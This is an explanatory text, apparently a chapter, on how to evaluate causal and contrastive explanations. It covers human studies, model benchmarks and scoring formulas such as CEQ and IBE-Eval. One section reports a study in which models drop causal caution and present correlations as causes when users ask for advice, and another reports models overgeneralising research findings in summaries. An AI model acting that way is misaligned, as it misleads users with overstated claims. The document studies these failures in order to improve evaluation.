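The answer about the warning sign names a real difference and states both sides clearly. An evaluator who only looked for words such as "while" or "unlike" would give it a high mark. The evaluator therefore has to check first whether the difference caused the outcome, which requires knowledge of the world that the answer can't supply.

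It helps to record which question an answer failed, as well as its score. The answers about the sign and the freezing air both score 0 when the foil is the road, but the sign answer would mislead the driver about what causes ice, while the freezing-air answer would only leave the driver's question unanswered. The statement point matters least, and an evaluator might drop it when the missing half is obvious. For example, most drivers already know that a road lies on the ground.

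When an answer gives several reasons, the evaluator should score each one separately, so that a correct reason doesn't hide a false one. An answer shouldn't lose marks for mentioning a shared cause, such as the freezing air, as background if it also gives the difference. If the contrast depends on two differences together, as with the road last night, a full score should require both.

The same questions apply when the fact is something a model said. Suppose a model always picks the first-named option, and someone asks why reversing the options changed its answer. The order of the options passes the test of difference, but heat loss fails it because the physics stayed the same.

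### Whether contrastive answers help people

An answer can meet the difference condition and still not help the reader. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested whether people learn more from advice that contrasts the right choice with the one they would probably have made.

Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a series of fictional people. For example, the AI recommended pilates for Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. A one-sided explanation listed everything in favour of pilates, including its intensity, its benefits and its usual group setting. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training, which may build muscle better, but that pilates does more for flexibility.

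To predict what people would choose, the researchers trained a simple statistical model on the choices of people who had no help. A second model, trained on an exercise scientist's choices, supplied the correct answers and identified where the two exercises differed. GPT-4 then turned those differences into prose. The researchers set the simulated AI that made the recommendations to be right 71.4% of the time, whereas people working alone were right about 30% of the time.

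The analysis covered 628 adults in the United States, each randomly assigned to one of five groups. Everyone answered five questions without help, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more without help. The researchers measured learning by the score on the last five questions, adjusted for the score on the first five.

| Help during the 14 questions | Correct afterwards, without help |
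|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| One-sided explanation | 39% |
| Contrast with a randomly chosen exercise | 41% |
| Contrast with the participant's own choice, shown after they chose | 43% |
| Contrast with the choice people were predicted to make | 47% |

People who saw the predicted contrast learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations (p = 0.02). The effect was fairly small (d = 0.35), at about 2.35 correct answers out of five instead of 1.95. While they had the AI's help, the two groups were similarly accurate (56% with the contrast and 58% with one-sided explanations).

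The benefit seems to depend on choosing a good foil. Explanations that contrasted the answer with a random exercise had the same format as those that used the predicted exercise, but their learning score was only two points higher than that of one-sided explanations. The evidence for this is weaker, because the gap between the predicted and random foils was only marginally significant (p = 0.09). The researchers point out that even a random exercise usually suited the fictional person in some way, so a worse foil might have produced a larger gap.

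Using the participant's own choice as the foil didn't produce significantly more learning than the one-sided explanation, though it should have worked best because nobody had to guess the foil. People in that group also felt less competent and less in control than those who saw the predicted contrast. Across the groups that had help from the AI, how competent people felt didn't correlate with how much they learned, so asking users whether an explanation taught them something would have been a poor substitute for testing them.

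In the study, contrastive explanations didn't help people notice when the AI was wrong. Participants followed its bad recommendations 58% of the time, whether the explanation was one-sided or used the predicted contrast. One likely reason is that whenever the AI made a mistake, the foil it offered was an even worse exercise. The study also tested only one task and measured learning only right afterwards.

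Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, studied trust instead of learning. A BDI agent is a program that chooses its actions from explicitly stated beliefs, desires and intentions, so software can find the reasons for an action directly. Winikoff's method removes the reasons unrelated to the foil, the alternative named in the question. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague was out of her office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. When the question is why it fetched its own card instead of borrowing a colleague's, only two parts remain, that it had a card and that it prefers using its own.

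Winikoff then showed people six scenarios involving a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with a full explanation, a contrastive one or none. The analysis used 104 responses. Median trust on a five-point scale was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones: 3.5 versus 3.0 for the robot (p = 0.009) and 3.67 versus 3.17 for the drone (p = 0.04). However, neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. The trust results are also less secure because Winikoff excluded 27 people whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed.

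People preferred the contrastive explanations in two scenarios and the full explanations in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Their ratings of explanation quality didn't differ significantly in any scenario. Winikoff suggests that some of the foils were not what people had in mind. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation gave the reason it hadn't tossed the pancake instead. It left out that the pancake was ready to flip, which someone would want to know if they were wondering why the robot flipped it at all.

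## Checking the causal claims in an answer

A reason can explain a contrast only if it is a true cause, and an answer often makes several causal claims. Suppose a council asks a model how to make an icy bridge safer. The model replies, "Bridges with heated decks have fewer winter crashes, so you should heat this one. Tuesday's crash wouldn't have happened on a heated deck."

An evaluator can check this reply in four steps:

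1. Find every causal claim, including the implicit ones.
2. Decide whether each claim asserts an association, the effect of an intervention or a counterfactual.
3. Ask whether the evidence supports a claim of that strength.
4. Look for reversed direction and common causes.

### Finding the claims

*Causal Language in Observational Studies* (2025) sorts the conclusions of research abstracts by their wording. Phrases such as "lead to", "increase", "contribute to" and "effective in" mark a causal claim. Adding words such as "may", "might" or "appear to" makes the claim conditional. "Associated with" and "linked with" mark a correlational claim, meaning only that two things occur together.

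The same work merges the conditional and correlational groups because general readers often can't tell them apart. An evaluator should keep them separate, since "heating may prevent crashes" is an uncertain claim about what heating does, while "heated bridges have fewer crashes" is a claim about crash counts and could be certain.

A list of causal words will miss implicit claims. The council's reply contains no causal verb before "so", but its advice makes sense only if heating the bridge would prevent crashes. Most advice depends on such a causal claim. Two sentences side by side can also imply one, as in "The city heated its bridges in 2019. Crashes fell by a third."

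The word "so" can introduce a conclusion rather than an effect. In "the road is wet, so it must have rained", the wet road is evidence of the rain, not its cause. A useful test is to rewrite the sentence as "changing X would change Y" and see whether the answer relies on that statement.

### Deciding what each claim asserts

Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The council's reply has a claim at each level.

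| Level | Claim in the reply | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Bridges with heated decks have fewer winter crashes. | Crash counts for heated and unheated bridges |
| Intervention | Heating this bridge would prevent crashes (implied by "so"). | An experiment, or a comparison that rules out other differences between the bridges |
| Counterfactual | Tuesday's crash wouldn't have happened on a heated deck. | Knowledge of what heating does, and the facts of Tuesday's crash |

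On the interventionist reading of "cause", the association isn't a causal claim, but it is the only evidence in the reply for the other two claims.

The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (Zhao, Yan and Hu, 2026) phrases the intervention question as "What if I do...?" and the counterfactual question as "What if I had done...?" It also separates general causal relations, such as smoking raising the risk of lung cancer, from particular ones, such as smoking causing one patient's cancer. Evidence for a general claim may not settle a particular one. Even if an experiment showed that heated decks prevent most winter crashes, Tuesday's crash might have happened because the driver fell asleep.

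The survey uses "intervention" more loosely than Pearl does, to mean an action introduced into a situation that a text describes. The model has to predict the outcome. A model could predict these outcomes well and still recommend actions that have no experimental support.

### Comparing the claim with the evidence

An answer exaggerates when its claim is stronger than the evidence. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) treats exaggeration this way, comparing two versions of a finding, such as those in a paper and a news article, on a four-point scale of causal strength. A finding that mentions no relationship scores 0, a correlational statement scores 1, and causal statements score higher. By that standard, the council's reply exaggerates within a single sentence, because it starts with a correlation and ends with advice that assumes causation.

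The evidence for a causal claim may be in the question, in a document the user supplied, or in general knowledge. A well-established claim doesn't always need a citation. It often helps to split a long claim into steps, because some steps may be better supported than others. For example, physics supports the claim that heating a bridge deck keeps ice off it. Whether less ice means fewer crashes depends on how many of the crashes ice causes and whether drivers speed up when the deck looks dry.

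The direction of a causal claim needs its own check. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) scores each causal link a model extracts with labels that include "correct", "reversed", "unclear" and "missing" direction. If bridges with ice warning signs have more crashes, a model might conclude that the signs distract drivers, but the council may have put the signs up because of the crashes. Dates would help, since a sign can't have caused crashes that happened before it went up.

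Two things can be associated because they share a cause, even when neither affects the other. Rich councils can afford to heat their bridges, and they may also spread more salt. Their heated bridges would then have fewer crashes even if the heating did nothing. The evaluator should ask what else differs between the groups being compared, and whether the answer or its source accounts for it.

### How well models recognise an explanation

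An evaluator with thousands of answers to check may want to use a model to judge them. The model would have to distinguish a reason that explains a statement from one that is merely true and on the same topic.

Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar (2025), in *CLEAR-3K*, tested this ability with 3,008 pairs of statements from teaching materials for school grades 9 to 12. Each pair has an assertion and a possible reason for it. The reason explains the assertion in 1,177 pairs. In another 718, both statements are true but the reason doesn't explain the assertion. For example, one pair asserts that the cerebellum controls movement and posture, and gives as the reason that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing. In the remaining 1,113 pairs, one of the statements is false.

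The researchers asked 21 open models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, whether each reason explained its assertion. Most of the larger models were good at rejecting pairs that contained a false statement (Qwen3-14B rejected 94% of them), but they did less well when both statements were true.

Accuracy is a poor measure for those pairs, because a model that always answered "yes" would be right 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect answers, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every answer is wrong. These are Qwen3-14B's answers when both statements were true:

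| | Model answered "yes" | Model answered "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Reason explains the assertion | 938 true positives (TP) | 237 false negatives (FN) |
| Reason doesn't explain it | 169 false positives (FP) | 546 true negatives (TN) |

The formula is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN) × (TN + FP) × (TP + FP) × (TN + FN)]

The numerator is 938 × 546 − 169 × 237 = 472,095. The denominator is the square root of 1,175 × 715 × 1,107 × 783, or about 853,349. Their ratio is 0.55.

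This is the highest score in the paper's results table. In the Qwen3 family, the score rises from 0.44 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.54 at 8 billion, but is only 0.55 at 14 billion and 32 billion. Qwen2.5 also levels off at 0.55.

Liu and colleagues conclude that small models reject too many explanations and large ones accept too many. Their table supports this for some model families but not others.

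| Model | Real explanations accepted | Non-explanations rejected | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 12% | 87% | −0.01 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 85% | 64% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 27% | 73% | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5, 72B | 87% | 66% | 0.55 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B | 79% | 65% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3, 14B | 80% | 76% | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3, 4B | 90% | 36% | 0.32 |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 93% | 36% | 0.37 |

The pattern fits Llama and Qwen2.5, but the smallest Gemma model already accepts far too many pairs as explanations, and Qwen3-14B rejects more non-explanations than the smaller Qwen3 model. The smallest Llama model answered "yes" to 12% of the real explanations and about 13% of the others, so its "no" answers had almost nothing to do with whether the pair was a real explanation.

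The figures for Phi-4-14B are inconsistent. The results table shows it accepting 78% of real explanations and rejecting 78% of the others, with an MCC of 0.55. The paper's counts (1,048 true positives, 129 false negatives, 238 false positives and 480 true negatives) give 89%, 67% and an MCC of 0.58. The two sets of figures may come from different runs. The model's errors are balanced in the table, but the counts show it clearly accepting too many explanations that it should reject.

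### What the CLEAR-3K scores measure

Liu and colleagues also argue that models mistake similarity of meaning for causation. Their main evidence comes from the Phi-4-14B results. Among the pairs where the reason didn't explain the assertion, the average similarity score was 0.571 when the model wrongly said "yes" and 0.547 when it correctly said "no". Among the pairs where the reason did explain the assertion, the averages were 0.590 for "yes" and 0.553 for "no".

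These gaps are small, the first roughly a third of a standard deviation and the second roughly half. Similarity is also a useful clue in this data set. The paper's averages and counts give a mean similarity of about 0.586 for the real explanations and about 0.555 for the others, so a model that judged the pairs well would also answer "yes" more often for similar ones.

The paper's significance tests add little, because the researchers ran them on synthetic data they had built to match the reported results. The conclusion that models rely on similarity is itself a causal claim based on an association. Testing it would require rewording the reasons to change their similarity but not their meaning, then checking whether the models' answers changed.

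The data set also probably includes pairs that don't concern causes. A quarter of the pairs (763) are from mathematics. In one of these, the assertion is that if two angles form a linear pair and one is 70°, the other is 110°, and the reason is that such angles always add up to 180°. The reason explains the assertion, but it doesn't cause anything. But removing the mathematics pairs would probably lower the scores, because the largest models from four of the families averaged 0.53 in mathematics, compared with 0.37 in physics and 0.32 in biology.

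The pairs don't state a foil, so some disagreements with the answer key could be about which contrast the reason has to explain. The researchers also report no human scores, so it is hard to know how much of the gap between 0.55 and 1 comes from the models and how much from the questions. All 21 models are from 2024 and 2025, so the plateau is weak evidence about the much stronger models of 2026. It is still a reason to test a model judge on pairs of true statements, including some in which neither statement explains the other, before relying on its verdicts.

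### Seeing causes that aren't there, and missing ones that are

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave models medical data in which the outcome was equally likely with or without the supposed cause. In one example, 40 of 100 patients who took a pill recovered, as did 40 of 100 who didn't.

The researchers created 1,000 cases like this, each a list of 20 to 100 patients, and asked three models from 2024 to rate the treatment's effectiveness. The correct rating was 0 and the maximum was 100. GPT-4o-mini's ratings averaged 75.7, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 40.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro's 33.1.

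Some treatments were established drugs, such as paracetamol for fever, which a model might reasonably rate above 0 from background knowledge. But the ratings were no lower for invented drugs and diseases, so background knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The scale is a bigger problem, because 0 is the lowest rating and so every error raises the average. The researchers also acknowledge that models may avoid extreme numbers, and they had no human participants for comparison. The results show that these models read the lists badly, but a rating of 33 doesn't necessarily mean that a model would have written "this drug works".

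Other researchers test whether models can identify causal links between events in a text. The survey by Zhao and colleagues uses "causal hallucination" for asserting a link that isn't there and "causal neglect" for failing to infer one that the text supports. *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (Zhao and Yan, 2026) reports that causal hallucination is particularly severe in models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. Training such models on suitable examples of written reasoning reduced it substantially.

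The survey suggests that models may learn to over-attribute causes because writers often mark a causal link with words such as "therefore" but rarely say that two events are unrelated. Neglect of real causes may come from later training that makes models more conservative, but both explanations are still guesses.

Two models can have the same accuracy and make opposite mistakes. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs*, tested older and smaller models on pairs of events from news articles, half of them causally linked. Across three ranges of text length, GPT-3.5-turbo averaged 68.3% accuracy and Qwen2.5-14B averaged 69.3%. But on the longest texts, GPT-3.5-turbo was right about 88% of the linked pairs and only 41% of the unlinked ones. On the shortest texts, Qwen2.5-14B was right about 40% of the linked pairs and 89% of the unlinked ones. (These percentages follow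 from the overall accuracy and the gap that the paper reports.)

Asking the models to reason step by step didn't fix the problem. It made Qwen2.5-14B neglect more causes, and on short and medium texts it made GPT-3.5-turbo neglect causes instead of over-attributing them.

The researchers had more success asking first whether the earlier event led to the later one, and then whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one, with everything unaffected by it held fixed. The method counts the link as causal if the later event is more likely with the earlier one than without it. Average accuracy on the same texts rose to 72.5%, and the average gap between linked and unlinked pairs fell to 11.6 points, from 23.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo and 28.3 for Qwen2.5-14B. The method also combined these two models, which had opposite biases, so the questions may not account for all of the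 improvement. The second question is still useful for human evaluators.

Models may also make more causal errors on unfamiliar topics. For *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Chi, Li and colleagues wrote causal questions from news published after their models' training data ended. All four models did worse on these than on older question sets, and Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the hard version. The researchers conclude that the models mostly recalled causal knowledge instead of working it out. However, the hard version also tested whether models could spot misleading false causes, so newness may not explain the whole drop. The models date from 2024 or earlier, but the finding suggests checking claims about new or unusual situations first.

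### Caution that disappears when the user wants advice

More recent models can recognise weak causal evidence, but they don't always mention that it is weak. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) uses six scenarios about companies that had adopted AI, each with a statistic that couldn't establish a cause. In one, companies that used AI had labour costs 15% lower on average, but they may have differed from other companies in size and industry. In another, companies that used AI agents held fewer meetings, but they may have adopted the agents because they wanted fewer meetings.

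Okumura gave each scenario to four models in two versions. One asked for an academic examination "from the perspective of causal relationships". The other asked for management advice that the user could present at a meeting. Each model answered each version ten times, for 480 responses in all.

A model judge scored the responses from 0 to 3. A response scored 0 if it treated the correlation as causal, and 1 if it added only a vague caveat. It scored 2 if it named a specific problem, such as a common cause or reverse causation, and 3 if it also explained what the evidence lacked, such as a control group. Okumura counted scores of 2 and 3 as cautious.

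In a second experiment, Okumura collected new advice and then asked the models to reconsider it "from the perspective of causal relationships".

| Model | Cautious when examining the data | Cautious when giving advice | Cautious after reconsidering advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 17% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% | 7% | 73% |

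Nearly all the cautious advice came from one scenario, in which the user asked how to judge whether to adopt AI. In the other five scenarios, the user wanted help with a proposal or an explanation, and only one response in 200 was cautious.

The models could identify the problems, since they did so when asked. The academic setting itself may not have made the difference, because the academic prompt and the follow-up both included an instruction to consider causal relationships, and the advice prompt didn't. The study therefore shows that models raise these problems when told to consider causation, but seldom do so without that instruction when asked for a recommendation.

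The study was also limited to scenarios about AI in organisations and prompts in Japanese. The judge, Claude Opus 4.7, was one of the models under test. Okumura, the only author, scored 50 responses independently and agreed with the judge on 90%, but all 50 were advice from Opus 4.7.

Even so, the difference is large enough to affect test design. If users will ask a model for advice, the evaluator should ask for advice too, because asking whether the data show causation would make the model look much more careful than it is in use. A follow-up request to reconsider may improve the answer, but the evaluator should score the first answer if that is the one users will see. The follow-up might also lead a model to retract sound causal claims. Okumura's scenarios can't test this, because the evidence was insufficient in all of them.

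### Overstated claims in summaries of research

A summary can turn "people who took the drug reported less pain" into "the drug reduces pain". This adds a causal claim and also generalises beyond the people in the study. The two errors often occur together, but a summary can generalise without adding a causal claim. For example, shortening "the drug reduced pain in 200 adults in a randomised trial" to "the drug reduces pain" only generalises, because the original claim is already causal.

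*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) measures the second error. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 6.72 times as high in the language models' summaries as in the original articles, and 4.85 times as high as in summaries that people had written of the same articles. The newer models, which at the time included ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, did worse. These figures are a good reason to compare a model's summary with its source, though they don't show how often models present an association as a cause.

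When models write summaries that are too broad, one possible reason is that they interpret generics more broadly than the scientists who wrote them intended. Generics are statements such as "the drug helps patients" that don't specify how many patients or which ones. *Generics in science communication* (2026) compares how laypeople, scientists and two leading models interpret them.

Sometimes the overstatement is already in the paper. In *Causal Language in Observational Studies*, a trained classifier found a causal claim in 31.0% of 81,132 conclusions. In an observational study, researchers record what happens without assigning anyone a treatment, so a causal conclusion needs extra support, which some of these papers may have provided. But a summary can match a paper's conclusion and still overstate what the study showed, so the evaluator should also read the methods and results.

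Software may eventually help with this comparison. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system trained to find the evidence for a claim in the body of a paper and score how far the claim overstates it. The work used more than 10,000 sets of claims and evidence from two machine learning conferences. The score covers overstatement in general, so someone would still have to check whether the overstatement was causal.

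### Scoring the support for a causal claim

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, include a scale for the causal claims in a model's answer about a patient. In shortened form, it is:

| Score | The answer's causal claims |
|---|---|
| 1 | Are wrong or lack support, and distort the conclusion or the proposed action |
| 2 | Depend on important unsupported assumptions, or confuse an association with the effect of an intervention |
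| 3 | Are broadly plausible, but omit an important qualification or go beyond what the case can establish |
| 4 | Are relevant, have support in the available information, and come with their main limitations |
| 5 | Are precise, weigh plausible alternatives where necessary, and go no further than the evidence |

Raters score claims on how well they are supported, not on whether they are the strongest kind. A rater may note whether a claim is an association, an intervention or a counterfactual, but a counterfactual gets no extra credit if the case doesn't call for one. If the task doesn't require a causal interpretation and the answer doesn't offer one, the rater marks the scale as not applicable. An unsupported causal claim counts against an answer even if the task didn't require one.

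The scale works outside medicine too. A better answer for the council would be that heating would keep ice off the bridge, but that the crash figures might partly reflect how much salt richer councils use. That answer makes no claim about Tuesday's crash and would probably score 4. Two careful raters could disagree about whether the original reply deserves a 1 or a 2. It confuses an association with the effect of an intervention, which earns a 2, but that confusion also leads directly to the proposed action, which fits the description of a 1.

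Okumura's scale has a narrower use because it rewards doubt about a causal claim, which is appropriate when the evidence is always too weak. A plain statement that a bridge ices first because it loses heat from below would score 0, even though that claim is well supported. The same statement could score 4 or 5 on the clinical scale.

Nobody has yet validated the clinical scale. Jiang and colleagues state that they haven't tested whether different raters give the same scores, whether the scale measures what it should, or whether it is useful in clinical practice. Anyone who adopts it should first have two people score the same answers independently and rewrite the descriptions they disagree on.

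## Scoring a causal explanation with a formula

A careful reader has to score every answer on the clinical scale, which is slow when there are thousands. A program can apply a formula to all of them quickly, and the same text always gets the same score. Many of these formulas compare the text with a reference, an explanation that a person wrote in advance.

BLEU and ROUGE, the best-known scores of this kind, come from machine translation and summarisation. BLEU measures how many of the words and short phrases in the model's text also appear in the reference. ROUGE usually measures how much of the reference appears in the model's text. Researchers often report both on a scale from 0 to 100.

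Suppose someone heats a copper block over a fire, burns their fingers, and wants to know why. The reference explanation is "Copper is a good thermal conductor." The answer "Heat passes quickly through this metal" makes the same point but shares no words with the reference, so it scores 0. "Copper is a poor thermal conductor" is false but shares five of the reference's six words. Adding more references could raise the paraphrase's score, but it wouldn't lower the score of the false statement.

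In *e-CARE*, Du, Ding and colleagues (2022) compared BLEU and ROUGE scores with people's judgements of whether an explanation was valid. They found almost no correlation (0.03 for BLEU and 0.02 for ROUGE).

Cui, Milikic and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Defeasibility in Causal Reasoning*, found something similar when they asked models for facts that would strengthen a causal link. GPT-3.5 scored 3.2 on BLEU, while BART, an older model they trained on their own examples, scored 7.7. Yet three specialists judged 88% of GPT-3.5's facts valid, which shows that mostly valid answers can get a very low BLEU score. The specialists didn't rate BART's facts, so the result doesn't show that BLEU ranked the two models wrongly.

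### The e-CARE questions

e-CARE is a set of 21,324 multiple-choice questions about causes and effects. Each question describes an event and asks which of two options is its more plausible cause or effect. It also comes with a sentence that explains the causal link. In one question, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it on a fire. The correct effect is that his fingers feel burnt, and the explanation is that copper is a good thermal conductor.

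Du and colleagues chose the explanations first. They took general statements from a large collection called GenericsKB, kept those with the highest quality ratings, and removed any that were too complex or only said what kind of thing something is, which left 19,746. Annotators then wrote a cause and an effect that a statement could explain, along with a wrong option. Software replaced wrong options that a language model could spot too easily.

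Starting from general statements lets one explanation cover several causal links. The statement about copper also explains why designers add copper tubes to a computer that disperses heat badly. Volunteers judged 89.5% of a sample of 200 explanations valid, so about one reference in ten is doubtful. This is another problem for any score that depends on matching the references.

### The Causal Explanation Quality score

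Du and colleagues proposed Causal Explanation Quality (CEQ), a score that needs no reference. They assume that a true causal link should have a strength of 1, and that a program will usually underestimate it. A good explanation supplies information that raises the estimate.

Let C be the cause, E the effect, X the explanation and cs the estimated causal strength. The score is the rise in strength once the explanation is added:

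CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)

To estimate the strength with the explanation, the program joins X to the cause, then to the effect, and keeps the higher result:

cs(C, E | X) = max[cs(C + X, E), cs(C, E + X)]

The strength between two texts comes from the strengths between their words. The program pairs every word in the cause with every word in the effect, adds up the strengths of the pairs, and divides by the total number of words:

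cs(C, E) = [sum of cs(w, v) for every w in C and v in E] / (N_C + N_E)

Here N_C and N_E are the numbers of words in the cause and the effect. The strength of a pair of words comes from counts in a large body of text:

cs(w, v) = Count(w, v) / [Count(w) × Count(v)^0.66]

Count(w, v) is how often w and v occur together, and Count(w) is how often w occurs. Dividing by the separate counts keeps words from looking like causes just because they are common. Earlier researchers chose the exponent, 0.66, by experiment.

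### A worked example

Take a shortened version of the copper question. The cause is "heated copper", the effect is "burnt fingers" and the explanation is "copper conducts heat". Suppose every word occurs ten times in a tiny body of text, so the divisor for any pair is 10 × 10^0.66, or about 45.7. These invented counts show how often each word occurs together with each word of the effect:

| | burnt | fingers |
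|---|---|---|
| heated | 6 | 1 |
| copper | 1 | 0 |
| conducts | 2 | 0 |
| heat | 6 | 1 |

The calculation has four steps:

1. **No explanation.** The two words of the cause have 8 co-occurrences with the effect, and the two texts have 4 words. The strength is 8 / 45.7 / 4 = 0.0438.
2. **Explanation joined to the cause.** Its three words add 10 co-occurrences, and there are now 7 words. The strength is 18 / 45.7 / 7 = 0.0563.
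3. **Explanation joined to the effect.** Suppose the words of the cause and the explanation occur together 5 times. The strength is 13 / 45.7 / 7 = 0.0406.
4. **CEQ.** The higher of the two results with the explanation is 0.0563, so CEQ is 0.0563 − 0.0438 = 0.0125.

To try the formula on other explanations, we assume that "blocks", "very", "well" and "indeed" never occur together with any word in the cause or effect, and that a repeated word is counted each time it appears.

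| Explanation | CEQ |
|---|---|
| Copper conducts heat. | 0.0125 |
| Heat conducts copper. | 0.0125 |
| Copper blocks heat. | 0.0063 |
| Copper conducts heat very well indeed. | −0.0044 |
| Copper conducts heat. Copper conducts heat. | 0.0175 |

The formula ignores word order, so nonsense made from the right words scores as well as the real explanation. "Copper blocks heat" is false, but it gets a positive score because "copper" and "heat" are related to the topic. It would score as well as the true explanation if "blocks" occurred near "burnt" as often as "conducts" does.

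Length also affects the score, because every added word increases the denominator. Adding three harmless words is enough to make a good explanation score worse than no explanation, while saying the same thing twice raises the score.

The formula also makes it too easy to get a positive score, because it adds up pairs of words but divides by the number of single words. In the example, the two words of the cause average four co-occurrences each with the effect, but an added word raises the estimate if it has more than two. When the cause and effect are equally long, added words raise the estimate if their links to the effect are, on average, more than half as strong as those of the cause's own words. Many statements on the right topic would therefore raise the estimate whether or not they were true.

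CEQ has no term for a foil either. "Copper conducts heat" would get the same score whether the asker had in mind a wooden block or an unheated copper block, although it explains only the contrast with the wooden block.

### How CEQ performs

Du and colleagues trained two models, GPT-2 and a GRU network, to write explanations and compared their output with human-written explanations. The results are now out of date, since GPT-2 dates from 2019 and the GRU network was even simpler.

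| Who wrote the explanations | BLEU | CEQ | Judged valid by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU network | 18.7 | 0.024 | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 32.0 | 0.105 | 20% |
| People | 35.5 | 0.144 | 89.5% |

Both scores rank the three correctly but place GPT-2 much closer to people than the validity judgements do. A later table in the paper gives GPT-2's CEQ as 0.035, with the same BLEU and validity figures. If that value is correct, CEQ separates GPT-2 from people much better than BLEU does.

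For individual explanations, CEQ had a correlation of 0.247 with people's judgements (p = 0.013). The paper calls this a Spearman correlation in the text and a Pearson correlation in the table. Either way, the correlation is weak, though higher than for BLEU or ROUGE.

For example, GPT-2 was asked why a doctor would raise the level of lysozyme in a patient with a bacterial infection. It wrote that lysozyme is a chemical that the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* produces to kill bacteria. Lysozyme does kill bacteria, which is the relevant point, but the human body makes its own. The explanation scored 0.193, well above the human average. Other false explanations get low CEQ scores, such as GPT-2's claim that vitamin C is an amino acid, which scored only 0.012.

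Cui and colleagues tested CEQ's central assumption, that its estimate of causal strength rises only when the added information supports the causal link. They collected 11,245 supporting statements and as many undermining ones. In one example, an earthquake leads to a country's economic decline. The high cost of rebuilding strengthens the link, and aid from neighbouring countries weakens it.

CEQ correctly treated 83.1% of the supporting statements as strengthening the link, but it did the same for 82.5% of the undermining ones, so it barely distinguished between them. The causes and effects averaged 9.5 and 9.6 words, and when the two are equal in length, added words need only half the strength of the original ones to raise the score. This probably explains part of the result, although the statements' vocabulary also matters. On COPA, an older set of questions about everyday causes, CEQ scored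 the true cause–effect pair higher than the false one 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Cui and colleagues proposed a replacement called CESAR. It also compares pairs of words, but a trained language model adjusts each word's representation to its context and sets how much each pair counts. CESAR rates "Fire starts" as a cause of "House burns" at 0.72, and "Fire does not start" at 0.25. It was a large improvement, correctly handling 84.6% of the supporting statements but only 75.8% of the undermining ones, and scoring 70.7% on COPA.

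### Inference to the best explanation

Another way to judge an explanation is to compare it with its rivals. The philosopher Gilbert Harman introduced the term "inference to the best explanation" in 1965 for accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than any rival. For example, someone who finds a hole in a bread bag and droppings on the shelf concludes that there is a mouse. A careless shopper could have torn the bag, but that wouldn't explain the droppings.

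Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) trace this idea in *Wiring the 'Why'*, a survey of how language models form and choose explanations. Harman thought the choice of explanation depends on considerations such as simplicity, plausibility and how much a hypothesis explains, but didn't say exactly what these involve. Lipton later divided the process into two stages, in which people first think of a few plausible candidates and then choose the best one.

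*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal, Valentino and colleagues, 2024) turns these stages into a method called IBE-Eval. A language model writes an explanation for each of two possible answers to a causal question. IBE-Eval scores both explanations and chooses the answer with the higher-scoring explanation.

The model has to write each explanation as a series of if–then steps and state the assumption behind each step. Suppose the premise is that a pin pricked a balloon and the conclusion is that the balloon deflated. The explanation might be: "If a pin pricks a balloon, then the balloon has a hole. If the balloon has a hole, then air escapes. If air escapes, then the balloon deflates." IBE-Eval computes five numbers, two of them for parsimony, which means simplicity:

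| Feature | How IBE-Eval computes it | Balloon example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | GPT-3.5 translates the steps into a logic program, and a solver tries to prove the conclusion from the premise. Success scores 1 and failure 0. | 1 |
| Parsimony: proof depth | The number of if–then rules in the proof | 3 |
| Parsimony: concept drift | The number of different nouns in the explanation that are in neither the premise nor the conclusion | 2 ("hole" and "air") |
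| Coherence | A model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another scores each step. IBE-Eval averages the scores. | High, since each "then" follows from its "if" |
| Uncertainty | A model trained on people's ratings of scientific statements scores how tentative the assumptions and summary sound. | Low, if they contain no words such as "may" or "probably" |

A linear regression combines the numbers into one score. The researchers set the weights using training questions, labelling an explanation 1 if it supported the correct answer and 0 if it didn't.

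### What IBE-Eval measures

Dalal and colleagues tested the method on COPA and on 500 e-CARE questions, with explanations from GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2. These models are from 2022 and 2023, so the figures are dated. The table shows the average results across the three models. Guessing would give 50%.

| How the explanation was chosen | COPA | e-CARE |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency alone | 53% | 54% |
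| Proof depth alone | 61% | 59% |
| Concept drift alone | 63% | 60% |
| Coherence alone | 63% | 57% |
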